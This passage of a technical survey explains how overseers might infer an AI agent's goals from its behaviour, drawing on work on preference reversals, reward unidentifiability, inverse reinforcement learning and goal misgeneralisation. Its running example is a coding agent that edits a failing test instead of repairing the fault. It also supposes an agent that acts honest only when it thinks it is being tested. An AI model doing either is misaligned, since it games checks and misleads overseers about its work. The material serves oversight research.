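Their general proof starts from a ranking that accounts for as many of the picks as possible and counts the menus on which the system departs from it. They first build trees for systems with one such exception. For a system with more, they take two of its exceptional menus and define two simpler systems, each of which follows the ranking on a different one of these menus and otherwise copies the original. Each has fewer exceptions, so the earlier steps of the proof give it a tree. A new decision-maker at the top then chooses between the two trees. On each of the two menus, one tree gives the ranking's pick and the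 other gives the original system's pick, which the new decision-maker ranks higher. The two trees agree on every other menu.

An AI system may also consist of several models that plan, write and review code in turn. If an observer knows only that each part looks ahead and pursues some goal, no behaviour of the whole system could contradict this. The observer also can't assume that the system as a whole has the ranking its choices suggest, since its parts may have different rankings and the system as a whole may have none.

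The theorem depends on allowing any number of decision-makers in any arrangement. Bossert and Sprumont discuss two earlier papers that made stricter assumptions. Indrajit Ray and Lin Zhou fixed the tree and who decides at each point, and found conditions that the choices must then meet. Yongsheng Xu and Zhou let each option appear at only one end point of the tree, which also rules out some patterns of choice. An observer who knows how a system passes work between its parts could use Ray and Zhou's approach.

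### Changes of plan

Comparing an agent's plans with its actions may not reveal whether it is naive. Suppose the coding agent's notes at the first menu contain a plan to repair the fault, but it later edits the test. Its preferences may have changed merely because the choice was now in front of it, or it may have had consistent preferences all along and discovered something about the fault. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows how hard it is to rule out the second explanation.

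In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack over an unhealthy one a week in advance. When they were unexpectedly allowed to change their minds at the end of the week, only about 20 per cent chose the healthy snack. Researchers often cite this as a clear case of inconsistent preferences.

Strack and Taubinsky describe consistent people who would also switch. On the day, each has a 20 per cent chance of feeling so full that the unhealthy snack is worth 5 less to them than the healthy one. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is worth 1 more. In advance, the expected difference is

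0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2

so they choose the healthy snack. On the day, 80 per cent of them prefer the unhealthy one. Their way of valuing snacks hasn't changed, but they now know how full they are.

The main theorem concerns options that lie along a line, such as amounts of work. It assumes that at each time the agent has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. It also assumes that the observer knows the agent's complete advance ranking and the exact probabilities of its later rankings, which is far more than a real experiment provides. Even so, the observer can rule out a consistent agent that maximises expected utility only if, for some pair of options, the agent prefers one in advance and always prefers the other later.

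For example, a coding agent could plan to repair the fault in 100 similar jobs, edit the test instead in 99 of them, and still be consistent. Editing would have to be slightly better than repairing in those 99 jobs and worse by more than 99 times that margin in the other one, and the agent would have to be unable to tell in advance which job that was. These values may be far-fetched, but the choices don't exclude them, so an observer who rejects them is relying on a judgement about what the agent is likely to value.

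Estimates of how inconsistent an agent is also depend heavily on the researcher's assumptions. In another example, someone plans to split a unit of work evenly between two consecutive days, but when the first day comes, they do only 45 per cent of the work that day on average. Economists describe this with a number β, by which the person multiplies future costs. A β below 1 means that they give extra weight to the present. Strack and Taubinsky list 14 sets of assumptions about how quickly the cost of effort rises and what the person learns when, all of which fit the data exactly. The usual assumptions give a β of 0.82 or 0.67, but the full range runs from 0.15 to 8.17, so the same choices could come from someone who gives extra weight to the future.

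Offering the agent a way to commit itself, such as locking the test file, doesn't remove the problem. Strack and Taubinsky show that researchers still can't identify inconsistency when they combine such decisions with data on changed plans. The published version, Strack and Taubinsky (2026), shows that researchers can identify it if they can put a price on the options. For example, they could ask people, both in advance and on the day, how much money paid in the distant future would persuade them to do the work. This works only if people's beliefs about the value of that money don't change in between. It is unclear what could serve as money for an AI agent.

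With an AI system, however, an observer may be able to control what the agent knows. The observer could show a fresh copy everything the original had learned by the second menu, then make it commit to a plan at the first menu. If informed copies always commit to repairing the fault, while agents that reach the second menu with the same information always edit the test, new information can't explain the difference.

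### Separating the goal from the planner

Every agent in this section so far has tried to get what it wanted at some point. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that without this assumption, even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal its goal. They wrote about machines inferring what humans want, but their reasoning applies equally to humans observing a machine.

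One model divides an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill and biases. The model assumes that the observer already knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, so observing more of the agent's behaviour could not help. The observer must find a planner and a reward function that together produce that policy.

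Many pairs of a planning method and a reward function can produce the same policy. Suppose the coding agent's policy is to continue at the first menu and repair the fault at the second. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gives at least three pairs that fit this policy.

| Planner | Reward for continuing or repairing | Reward for reporting or editing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
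| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |
| Continues and repairs whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

A perfectly rational agent, a perfectly irrational agent with the opposite goal, and an agent with no goal can act identically in every state. Any reward function fits any policy, since the observer can always pair that reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and simply produces the policy.

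This matters if someone acts on the inferred goal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem about a helper that knows nothing about which reward function is right. Whatever the helper does, its loss compared with the best it could have done is at least half the greatest possible loss under some reward function.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a programmer who has the policy can build each of the three pairs in the table with a few extra lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the true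 pair also gives an opposite pair of nearly the same complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann prove these claims for any programming language in which such operations are short.

They argue, but don't prove, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the odd ones. To describe a human correctly, it would have to include the exact size of every bias. For example, it would have to account for an experiment in which thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, with a seemingly stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't settle them.

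This is the weakest step in the argument. The shortest program that produces an agent's behaviour might work by representing a goal and planning how to reach it. The true pair would then be about as simple as the policy, and the odd pairs would be slightly longer because they would have to contain the policy. The argument might also prove too much, since a physicist could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that ever happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. In the argument's favour, the true pair has to specify which of an agent's actions are mistakes, as well as what the actions are. That information makes the true pair longer unless it follows from the policy in some simple way, which nobody has found. And even if the true pair were among the simplest, its opposite would be only a few lines longer, which is weak evidence about whether an agent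 loves or hates what it does.

Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem, because the planner that ignores rewards takes no longer to run than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other two pairs can be nearly as fast if the planner can read the code that computes the reward.

Looking inside an agent might reveal preferences that a single action doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, although her goals are opposite. If we could read the procedure she follows, we might see whether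 it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. But this works only if we know what the parts of the procedure represent, and the parts of a brain or neural network aren't labelled.

Otherwise, the observer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that can't be learned from observation. They note that people often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, and infer that people must already share such assumptions. The observer can exclude the perfectly irrational planner by assuming that the coding agent does better than chance at getting what it wants, and can exclude the planner that ignores rewards by assuming that the agent would act differently if it had a different goal. The first pair in the table is consistent with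 both assumptions, because that agent is rational and wants to perform those actions. To exclude this pair, the observer has to assume something about the reward function, for instance that it depends on the state of the software and not on the actions themselves.

An overseer can get some evidence about how an AI agent plans by giving it many tasks with known goals. If the agent finds efficient ways to achieve whatever it is told to achieve, it is capable of rational planning. But the overseer still has to assume that the agent plans the same way when it pursues a goal that nobody gave it.

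## When does inverse reinforcement learning recover an agent's reward function?

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't infer both an agent's goal and its way of planning from its behaviour, so inverse reinforcement learning takes the way of planning as given. The observer starts with the states, the actions, the probability of each next state after each action, the discount factor, a decision model, and either the agent's whole policy or some trajectories. The output is a reward function that would have produced this behaviour or, more usefully, the set of all such functions. These are usually Markov rewards, so the method will misdescribe an agent whose preferences don't fit that form, such as one that wants two modules to use the same library.

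### What an optimal policy shows

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) formally introduced the problem and described every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose a program has two versions, the fast A and the readable B. At each step one version is in use, and an agent can keep it or swap it for the other. The agent always keeps A and swaps B for A. Let R(A) and R(B) be the rewards for a step with each version in use.

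Keeping A forever is worth R(A)/(1 − γ). Starting with B and then swapping is worth R(B) + γR(A)/(1 − γ). The agent's policy is therefore optimal if and only if R(A) ≥ R(B). An observer can't infer from the policy how much better A is, or whether it is better at all.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the general condition for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

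(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state, and I is the identity matrix. Each row of P_a gives the probability of each next state after action a, and P_π does the same for the action that the policy takes. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward from each state if the agent follows the policy. The average value of the next state must be at least as high under the policy's action as under any other action.

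A reward of 0 in every state always satisfies this condition, because every state is then worth 0 and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. Any other constant reward satisfies it too. More experiments can't rule out a constant reward, because every action the observer could see is optimal under it.

Ng and Russell proposed a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit the agent's behavior. As Amin and Singh describe it, the observer picks the reward function that makes the agent's actions beat the next-best actions by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is small, this gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of −1. But an agent with rewards of 0.1 and 0 would have behaved the same way, so the size of the inferred difference comes from the rule rather than from the agent's behavior.

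### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward function have no effect on what is optimal. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and define a new reward

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. This change is called potential shaping. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. All trajectories from the same start gain or lose the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same. (If a job can end, all its endings need the same potential, such as 0.)

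The coding agent with the failed test might be rewarded only for the final outcome, with γ = 0.9. We can shape this reward by giving the second menu, where the agent can repair the fault or edit the test, a potential of −5 and everything else a potential of 0. Choosing "Continue" then reduces the agent's reward by 4.5, and leaving the second menu increases it by 5, which is worth 4.5 when discounted to the start. The two changes cancel, so the agent behaves as before. But an observer who recovered the shaped reward might conclude that the agent strongly dislikes continuing and strongly likes finishing, whether it repairs the fault or edits the test.

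### Agents that randomise

An optimal agent needs only one action in each state, so its policy shows which action is best but not by how much. An agent that sometimes takes other actions can reveal more. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) analyses agents that value randomness for its own sake. At each step, such an agent receives its ordinary reward f(s, a) plus λ times the entropy of its choice, calculated with natural logarithms. The weight λ is positive, and a larger λ makes the agent more random.

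The best policy for this agent is

π(a|s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/λ)

where

Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of what follows, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. If γ is 0, this is the logit model with utilities f/λ.

Taking logarithms of the first equation and rearranging gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

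with v written for the unknown value function. The observer knows λ, γ, the policy and the chances of each next state, but not v. Cao and colleagues prove that v can be any function of the state.

To see why, choose any numbers for v and calculate f from the formula. Putting this f back into the equation for V, with v as the value of the next state, gives

λ log Σₐ [π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ)] = v(s)

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the equation for the agent's value function. It is also the only solution. If two solutions differed by at most g in any state, the equation would imply that they differed by at most γg, and since γ is below 1, they can't differ at all. The agent with reward f therefore has value function v and follows exactly the observed policy.

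With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves one reward value per state undetermined. It also means that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is consistent with the decision model.

Suppose the agent with the two versions now keeps A 80 per cent of the time, and swaps B for A 80 per cent of the time. Let γ be 0.5 and λ be 1. Two choices of v give these rewards:

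| Version in use and action | Probability | Pro-A reward: v(A) = 4, v(B) = 0 | Pro-B reward: v(A) = 0, v(B) = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, keep | 0.8 | 1.78 | −0.22 |
| A, swap | 0.2 | 2.39 | −3.61 |
| B, keep | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.39 |
| B, swap | 0.8 | −2.22 | 3.78 |

Under the pro-A reward, the agent gains from every step with A in use and loses from every step with B, and the pro-B reward reverses this. Both agents still spend most of their time with A.

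An agent with the pro-B reward keeps leaving B because swapping is worth more to it than keeping B. When B is in use, swapping earns it 3.78 immediately, and A is worth nothing to it afterwards. Keeping B earns 0.39 immediately, plus half of 4 for still having B at the next step, for a total of 2.39. The difference of 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, so the agent swaps four times in five.

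The two rewards differ only by potential shaping, so an observer can use either to predict the agent in this environment. But they rank A and B in opposite orders if someone makes the agent keep one version permanently. Under the pro-A reward, keeping A yields 1.78 a step and keeping B yields −1.61. Under the pro-B reward, A yields −0.22 and B yields 0.39.

### Separating present reward from future value

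The policy mixes what an action earns now with what its next state is worth later. An observer can separate them by watching how the same reward function plays out under a second discount factor. For the agent with γ = 0.5, the log-odds of keeping A are

1.39 = f(A, keep) − f(A, swap) + 0.5[v(A) − v(B)]

An agent with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0 ignores the future, so its log-odds of keeping A are f(A, keep) − f(A, swap). If it keeps A 35 per cent of the time, its log-odds are about −0.61, so v(A) − v(B) must be 4. The pro-A reward is then correct up to a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect any choice. If the pro-B reward were correct, the agent would have kept A 97 per cent of the time.

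Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors or different chances of each next state. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the discount factors, and E₁ and E₂ the averages over next states. Their condition is that if

w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)]

for every state and action, then w₁ or w₂ must be constant. Each side is a change to the reward that one of the two policies would fail to reveal. The condition therefore says that only a constant can escape both. When it holds, the two policies identify the reward up to a constant, or else no reward fits them both. In the second case, the observer has learned that something in the assumptions is wrong, which one policy could never have shown.

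Two environments can satisfy the condition and still be too alike for practical use. For example, if a swap fails once in a hundred tries in the second environment and the discount factor stays at 0.5, the agent would keep A about 79.8 per cent of the time under the pro-A reward and 80.2 per cent under the pro-B reward. Telling these rates apart reliably would take well over 100,000 observed choices. More generally, Cao and colleagues note that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies don't become large errors in the inferred reward.

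The result for a changed environment also requires that the reward depend only on the state and action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, the observer can't detect potential shaping by changing the environment, because the added terms cancel whichever states the actions lead to. Changing the discount factor would still let the observer detect it.

It isn't obvious how an overseer would change an AI agent's discount factor, but a known deadline can have a similar effect. At the last step before the deadline, the agent with the two versions has no future to consider, so it would act like one with a discount factor of 0 if nothing else depends on the final state. Cao and colleagues show that an agent's policy under a deadline identifies an unchanging reward up to a constant if the agent's actions can lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states. For the agent with the two versions,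 a deadline two steps away is enough.

A stronger assumption, that the reward depends only on which version is in use, can replace the second observation. Keeping and swapping must then earn the same at any given step, and 1.39 = 0.5[v(A) − v(B)], so a step with A earns 2.77 more than a step with B. Neither reward in the table satisfies this assumption. Cao and colleagues prove that, when each action has only one possible result, the assumption identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if chains of direct links connect all the states. Two states are directly linked if the agent could go to either of them from the same state.

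### From a policy to one trajectory

To learn a complete policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, an observer must see it visit every state many times. A single trajectory shows the agent's actions only in the states it visited. For an optimal agent, Amin and Singh count a reward function as consistent with a trajectory if some choice of actions in the unseen states would make the whole policy optimal for that reward function. This is why four rankings were still possible after the observer saw "Continue".

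Even many trajectories may miss a rare state. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives a bound on the number of trajectories needed when an agent always takes the same action in the same state. If such an agent can visit ten states, and reaches the rarest in one job out of 100, about 530 jobs are enough to give a 95 per cent chance of seeing them all. What the agent would do in states its policy never reaches stays unknown. For example, an agent that always reports the failed test never shows what it would do at the second menu.

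If the agent randomises over all its actions, a trajectory can only make some reward functions less likely. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, works with these probabilities. It applies the logit model at each step, with the agent's best possible total reward after each action as the utility. For a trajectory with states sₜ and actions aₜ, the likelihood of the actions is

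∏ₜ exp[βQ\*(sₜ, aₜ)] / Σₐ exp[βQ\*(sₜ, a)]

where β says how reliably the agent picks better actions, and Q\* depends on the reward function under consideration. The chances of each next state are the same for every reward function, so they cancel. Bayes's rule then combines the likelihood with the prior, the probability that the observer gave the reward function beforehand.

An agent can rank reporting (R), repairing (P) and editing (E) in six ways. If the best outcome is worth 2, the middle one 1 and the worst 0, with no discounting and β set to 2, an agent that ranks R first continues 12 per cent of the time. The figure is 88 per cent if R is in the middle and 98 per cent if R is last. If all six rankings are equally likely at first, seeing "Continue" lowers the probability that R is first from 33 to 6 per cent.

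As before, "Continue" is no evidence about whether the agent prefers repairing to editing, so the observer's belief depends entirely on the prior. An observer who was 90 per cent sure beforehand that the agent prefers repairing is still 90 per cent sure.

If the next entry in the log is "edit", the trajectory is evidence about what the agent prefers. An observer who started at 50 per cent is now 93 per cent sure that the agent prefers editing, while one who started out confident in the agent is 58 per cent sure.

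Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 can make some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen anything. In the coding example, if the rewards for R, P and E are independent and uniform, "Continue" is optimal two thirds of the time because it leads to two outcomes and "Report" leads to one. Lazzati and Metelli propose priors that make all the relevant policies equally likely in a given environment, though the same priors may favor some policies in another environment.

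### Choosing what the agent faces

If an agent's behavior in one environment is consistent with several reward functions, the observer can choose the next environment to tell them apart. Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever this doesn't lengthen its route. A maze with different walls shows that y is rewarding. Another shows that the agent prefers y if y is at most four steps away and x is at least 11 steps away. If the discount factor were 0.8, y would have to be worth at least about a fifth as much as x.

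Amin and Singh first consider an observer who can decide where every action leads. They assume that the agent always acts optimally and that its rewards depend only on the state. The observer begins by pairing up the states and, in each pair, letting the agent choose between staying in one forever and moving to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, as in a knockout tournament. The observer can find the worst state in the same way.

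In every remaining state, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. The observer makes the gamble less attractive next time if the agent takes it, and more attractive if the agent refuses. This applies the lottery method of measuring utility to all the states at once. For 1,024 states and a precision of 0.01, about 27 experiments are enough.

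These experiments recover everything about the reward function except its scale and an added constant, provided that the reward is not the same in every state. Amin and Singh argue that nothing of interest is lost, because when rewards depend only on states, the scale and the constant don't affect behaviour in any environment.

Real observers can choose from fewer environments, so Amin and Singh propose picking the one that would eliminate the most remaining reward functions even if the agent reacted in the least informative way. They prove that this strategy needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible one.

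One experiment tested the method on mazes of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Across many mazes and settings, the best result from a single maze still had an average error of more than 5 on the square with the largest error. Using a series of well-chosen mazes was effective at recovering the rewards.

An overseer can run this kind of experiment on an AI agent more easily than on a person or a mouse, for instance by making repair impossible in the coding job. But the experiment works only if the agent still ranks the outcomes in the same way. If the agent treats an artificial job as a test and values appearing honest in tests, the observer may recover a reward function that doesn't apply elsewhere.

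### When the decision model is slightly wrong

No real agent fits a decision model exactly. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They study three models: an agent that always acts optimally, the entropy-regularised agent of Cao and colleagues, and the logit agent of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

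If the model is correct and the environment stays the same, the remaining ambiguity is harmless for the two random models, because all the reward functions that fit the policy rank all policies in the same order, as the pro-A and pro-B rewards do. An optimal policy reveals less, because in all but the very smallest environments, the reward functions that fit it can rank the other policies differently.

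An observer who assumes the logit model can be quite wrong about how the agent errs and still infer a reward with the right optimal policies, as long as the agent tries every action sometimes and, in each state, takes the best actions most often. If the observer also wants the right ranking of all policies, they can be wrong only about how random the agent is. The same holds for the model in which the agent values entropy. The assumption that the agent is always optimal is not robust to any error, in the sense that Skalse and Abate define.

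The two random models aren't interchangeable either. An agent that values entropy may most often take an action that isn't the best by ordinary reward, because that action leads to states where the agent can act more randomly. An observer who applied the logit model to such an agent could infer the wrong optimal policies.

Mistakes about the environment can be much worse. Suppose a coding agent runs a flaky test that passes half the time. One reward function gives 1 for either result, and another gives 1,001 for a pass and −999 for a failure. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the chance of a pass rises to 51 per cent, the first still averages 1 but the second averages 21. Swapping the second function's rewards for a pass and a failure gives an average of −19. A tiny change in the environment can therefore make two previously indistinguishable reward functions imply opposite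 choices about running the test.

Potential shaping causes the same problem when the discount factor changes. Shaping with a discount factor of γ₁ does not fully cancel for an agent with a discount factor of γ₂. It leaves an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) for reaching s′, which can be made as large as we like by scaling up Φ.

Skalse and Abate measure such disagreements on a scale from 0, for reward functions that rank all policies alike, to 1, for opposite ones. Under all three models, any policy the observer sees fits some pair of reward functions whose disagreement is arbitrarily close to 1 in an environment with even slightly different probabilities of each next state. The same is true with a slightly different discount factor, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens next. An observer who is even slightly wrong about these probabilities or the discount factor can't guarantee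 an error below 0.5, roughly because two agents with opposite goals could have produced the same policy, and any single answer is at least 0.5 away from one of their reward functions.

These are worst cases. In the flaky-test example, the smaller the change in the environment, the more extreme the rewards have to be, so the problem is less serious for an observer with good reason to think that the agent's rewards are moderate. Skalse and Abate similarly qualify another of their results, that small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Their proof relies on agents that are nearly indifferent between their options, which they accept are unlikely. An agent that barely prefers A to B might choose A 50.1 per cent of the time, while one that barely prefers B might choose A 49.9 per cent of the time.

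The discount factor is still a concern because researchers often set it somewhat arbitrarily, as Skalse and Abate note, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which value produced a policy. A more elaborate decision model wouldn't necessarily help, because their result covers any model under which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged.

### Averaging over what remains

Someone who has to act before knowing which reward function is correct can average over those that fit the agent's behaviour. To transfer an agent's behaviour to a new environment, Lazzati and Metelli look for the policy with the smallest average loss across all compatible reward functions, measuring loss against the best policy for each one.

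A policy's expected total reward is linear in the rewards, so the average of its totals under many reward functions equals its total under the average reward function. The observer can therefore average the reward functions first and plan only once.

With their priors, this average, or centroid, has an exact formula. For an optimal agent, the rescaled centroid gives 1 to the action taken in each visited state and 0 to the other actions there. For an entropy-regularized agent, the centroid is log π(a|s), which is also the reward that Cao and colleagues' formula gives when v is 0 everywhere and λ is 1. So for the agent with the two versions, the pro-A and pro-B tendencies average out, and neither version is better in itself.

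If the decision model is correct, planning with the centroid in the original environment produces a policy that is also optimal under the agent's true reward. In a new environment, planning with the centroid tends to reproduce the agent's original actions. Lazzati and Metelli reversed the controls on a simulated grid, so that the "left" action moved right. The centroid-based policy still tended to repeat the original agent's actions in the squares that agent had visited.

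For the coding agent that continued and repaired the fault, the centroid rewards continuing and repairing for their own sake. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gave the same reward to an agent that just wants to perform those actions. Averaging is a reasonable way to act under uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether the agent cared about working software.

### Learning the link from examples

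Another approach learns from agents whose goals the observer already knows. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with those agents' rewards. The network learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a hand-specified model of how agents make decisions. Given a few trajectories from a new agent, it predicts the reward of any state.

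Schwarzer and colleagues prove that the network's predictions approach the average over possible rewards given the observed behaviour, if the network is flexible enough, has enough data and finds the best fit. Here the examples supply both the prior and the link from goals to actions. The theorem requires the new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the examples.

One test of the method used a simulated robot arm. In one set of tasks, the arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching towards the goal, without picking anything up. Scores were scaled so that 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer than at the start. A policy trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for training on the true rewards and 0 or less for standard imitation methods.

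The network also correctly inferred the goals of arms that consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as the goal's location could still be worked out from their movements. We can therefore use examples with known goals to distinguish an agent that pursues a goal from one that reliably does the opposite.

The method needed many examples for picking and placing, the harder task. With demonstrations that circled a wrong position, it scored 0.78 on that task when given 1,280 tasks and 10,000 labelled states for each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states for each, it scored 0.02, although it still scored 0.50 on simple reaching. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere a policy might go, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the policy could exploit without doing the task.

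An overseer could build such a dataset by training many AI agents on known rewards and recording what they do. The overseer would then have to assume that the new agent resembles the recorded ones, instead of assuming how agents plan. An agent that picked up an unintended goal during training might not resemble them, and the network would still return a reward function for it.

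## Do a trained network's actions reveal a goal?

Inverse reinforcement learning can return a reward function for any agent, including one that has no goal. This matters for AI systems because nobody writes their policies by hand. Developers run a neural network, score the results and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an action) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After training, the network can run without any scores.

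The same parameters produce the agent's actions in every state, so an adjustment that improves its results in some states can also change what it does in others. Suppose a coding agent trains on jobs in which a test fails, and its network doesn't distinguish faults it can repair from faults it can't. It continues with probability p in all these jobs. Continuing earns 1 in the 90 per cent of jobs where repair is possible and −1 in the rest, while reporting always earns 0. The average reward is

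0.9p − 0.1p = 0.8p

so training pushes p towards 1. The agent then continues even when repair is impossible and reporting would earn more. An observer who saw only one of those jobs, and assumed that the agent acted optimally in it, would wrongly infer that the training reward favoured continuing there.

The agent may not have compared continuing with reporting in any of these jobs. Training may have strengthened a response that usually earned reward. But training can also produce a network that compares its options. If the jobs vary enough, no fixed response scores well in all of them, and a network that predicts the outcome of each action may do better. So knowing that an agent learned its policy doesn't settle whether it took a particular action to achieve a goal.

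### A goal, a habit or an imitation

The entry "Continue" in the coding agent's log has at least three possible explanations. The agent may want working software and expect to repair the fault. It may have a habit of continuing whenever it sees a failed test. Or it may be imitating its training data. Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, which includes many records of programmers at work, and most programmers carry on after a failed test.

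All three explanations fit the log, but they predict different actions if the job changes. In the table, the goal is working software, and the agent would rather report a failure than edit the test.

| Change to the job | Goal | Habit | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair is impossible, and the agent knows it | Reports | Continues | Does what programmers usually do when stuck |
| The software has the same fault, but no test fails | Repairs the fault if it notices | Has nothing to respond to | Does what programmers usually do without a failed test |
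| The files look like a careless beginner's work | Acts as before | Acts as before | May work carelessly too |

One such test can mislead. An agent with a goal may continue in the first case because it doesn't realize repair is impossible, which makes it look like an agent with a habit. The explanations also overlap, since an agent that imitates people pursuing a goal will adapt its actions much as they would. The observer needs to see how the agent responds to several changes to the job, and to know that it understood them.

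In 2022, groups led by Lauro Langosco and Rohin Shah published experiments on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent acts competently in a new environment but pursues something its designers didn't intend. Langosco's group trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end.

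Throughout training, an agent that wanted the coin would have acted the same way as one that wanted to reach the end of the level, so nobody could have told them apart by watching. The agents' behavior in the new levels showed that they weren't simply pursuing the coin. It was weaker evidence that they had a different goal, because a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would have produced much the same runs.

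### Predicting preferences from training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use agents' training to predict what they would pursue in new environments. The agents moved through random eight-by-eight mazes towards a goal object, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and ended the run, and every other step gave a reward of -0.1. Each goal had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each and 96 on one goal followed by another. They later trained another 190 agents with a worthless second object in the maze.

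They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first, if either. The training did not require the agents to choose consistently between such pairs, but they mostly did. Brown and Young used a version of the logit model to fit one score per object to three quarters of an agent's pairs. For 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

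An agent might approach a red cross because of its colour, its shape or both. Shape generally mattered more than colour, especially if the goal was a cross. An agent trained on red crosses pursued other crosses much more than other red objects, but one trained on a red goal of a different shape relied mainly on colour.

Agents also kept some preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When two successive goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more, and the new feature less, than when the goals had nothing in common.

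Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that uses ten underlying numbers for each agent, which together determine the value of each colour and shape. An object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and reaching no object has a value of 0. The logit model then turns these values into probabilities.

Brown and Young's model represents training as a series of small changes that make the agent more likely to reach its goal. A term that favours some randomness stops the changes once the goal's value is 1.43, when the agent reaches the goal 81 per cent of the time. All 298 agents share the model's 57 fitted constants, which include the rates at which training on one feature changes the value of that feature and of the others.

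This explains the weak effect of a new feature. If an agent already values red when it starts training on red crosses, the goal's value starts closer to 1.43, so the value of crosses has less room to rise. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". A rat that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

Putting the fitted constants into the model gives these predictions for two training histories:

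| | Trained on red crosses | Trained on red rings, then red crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Value of red | −0.19 | 0.99 |
| Value of crosses | 1.63 | 0.44 |
| Value of a red cross | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Reaches a blue cross before a red plus | 57% | 21% |
| Reaches the red plus first | 12% | 40% |
| Reaches neither | 32% | 39% |

Both agents give a red cross the same value, so the model predicts that they will pursue it equally often. But they have opposite preferences between a blue cross and a red plus. An observer who saw one of them walk to a red cross couldn't tell which preference it had, but could make a reasonable guess after learning how it was trained.

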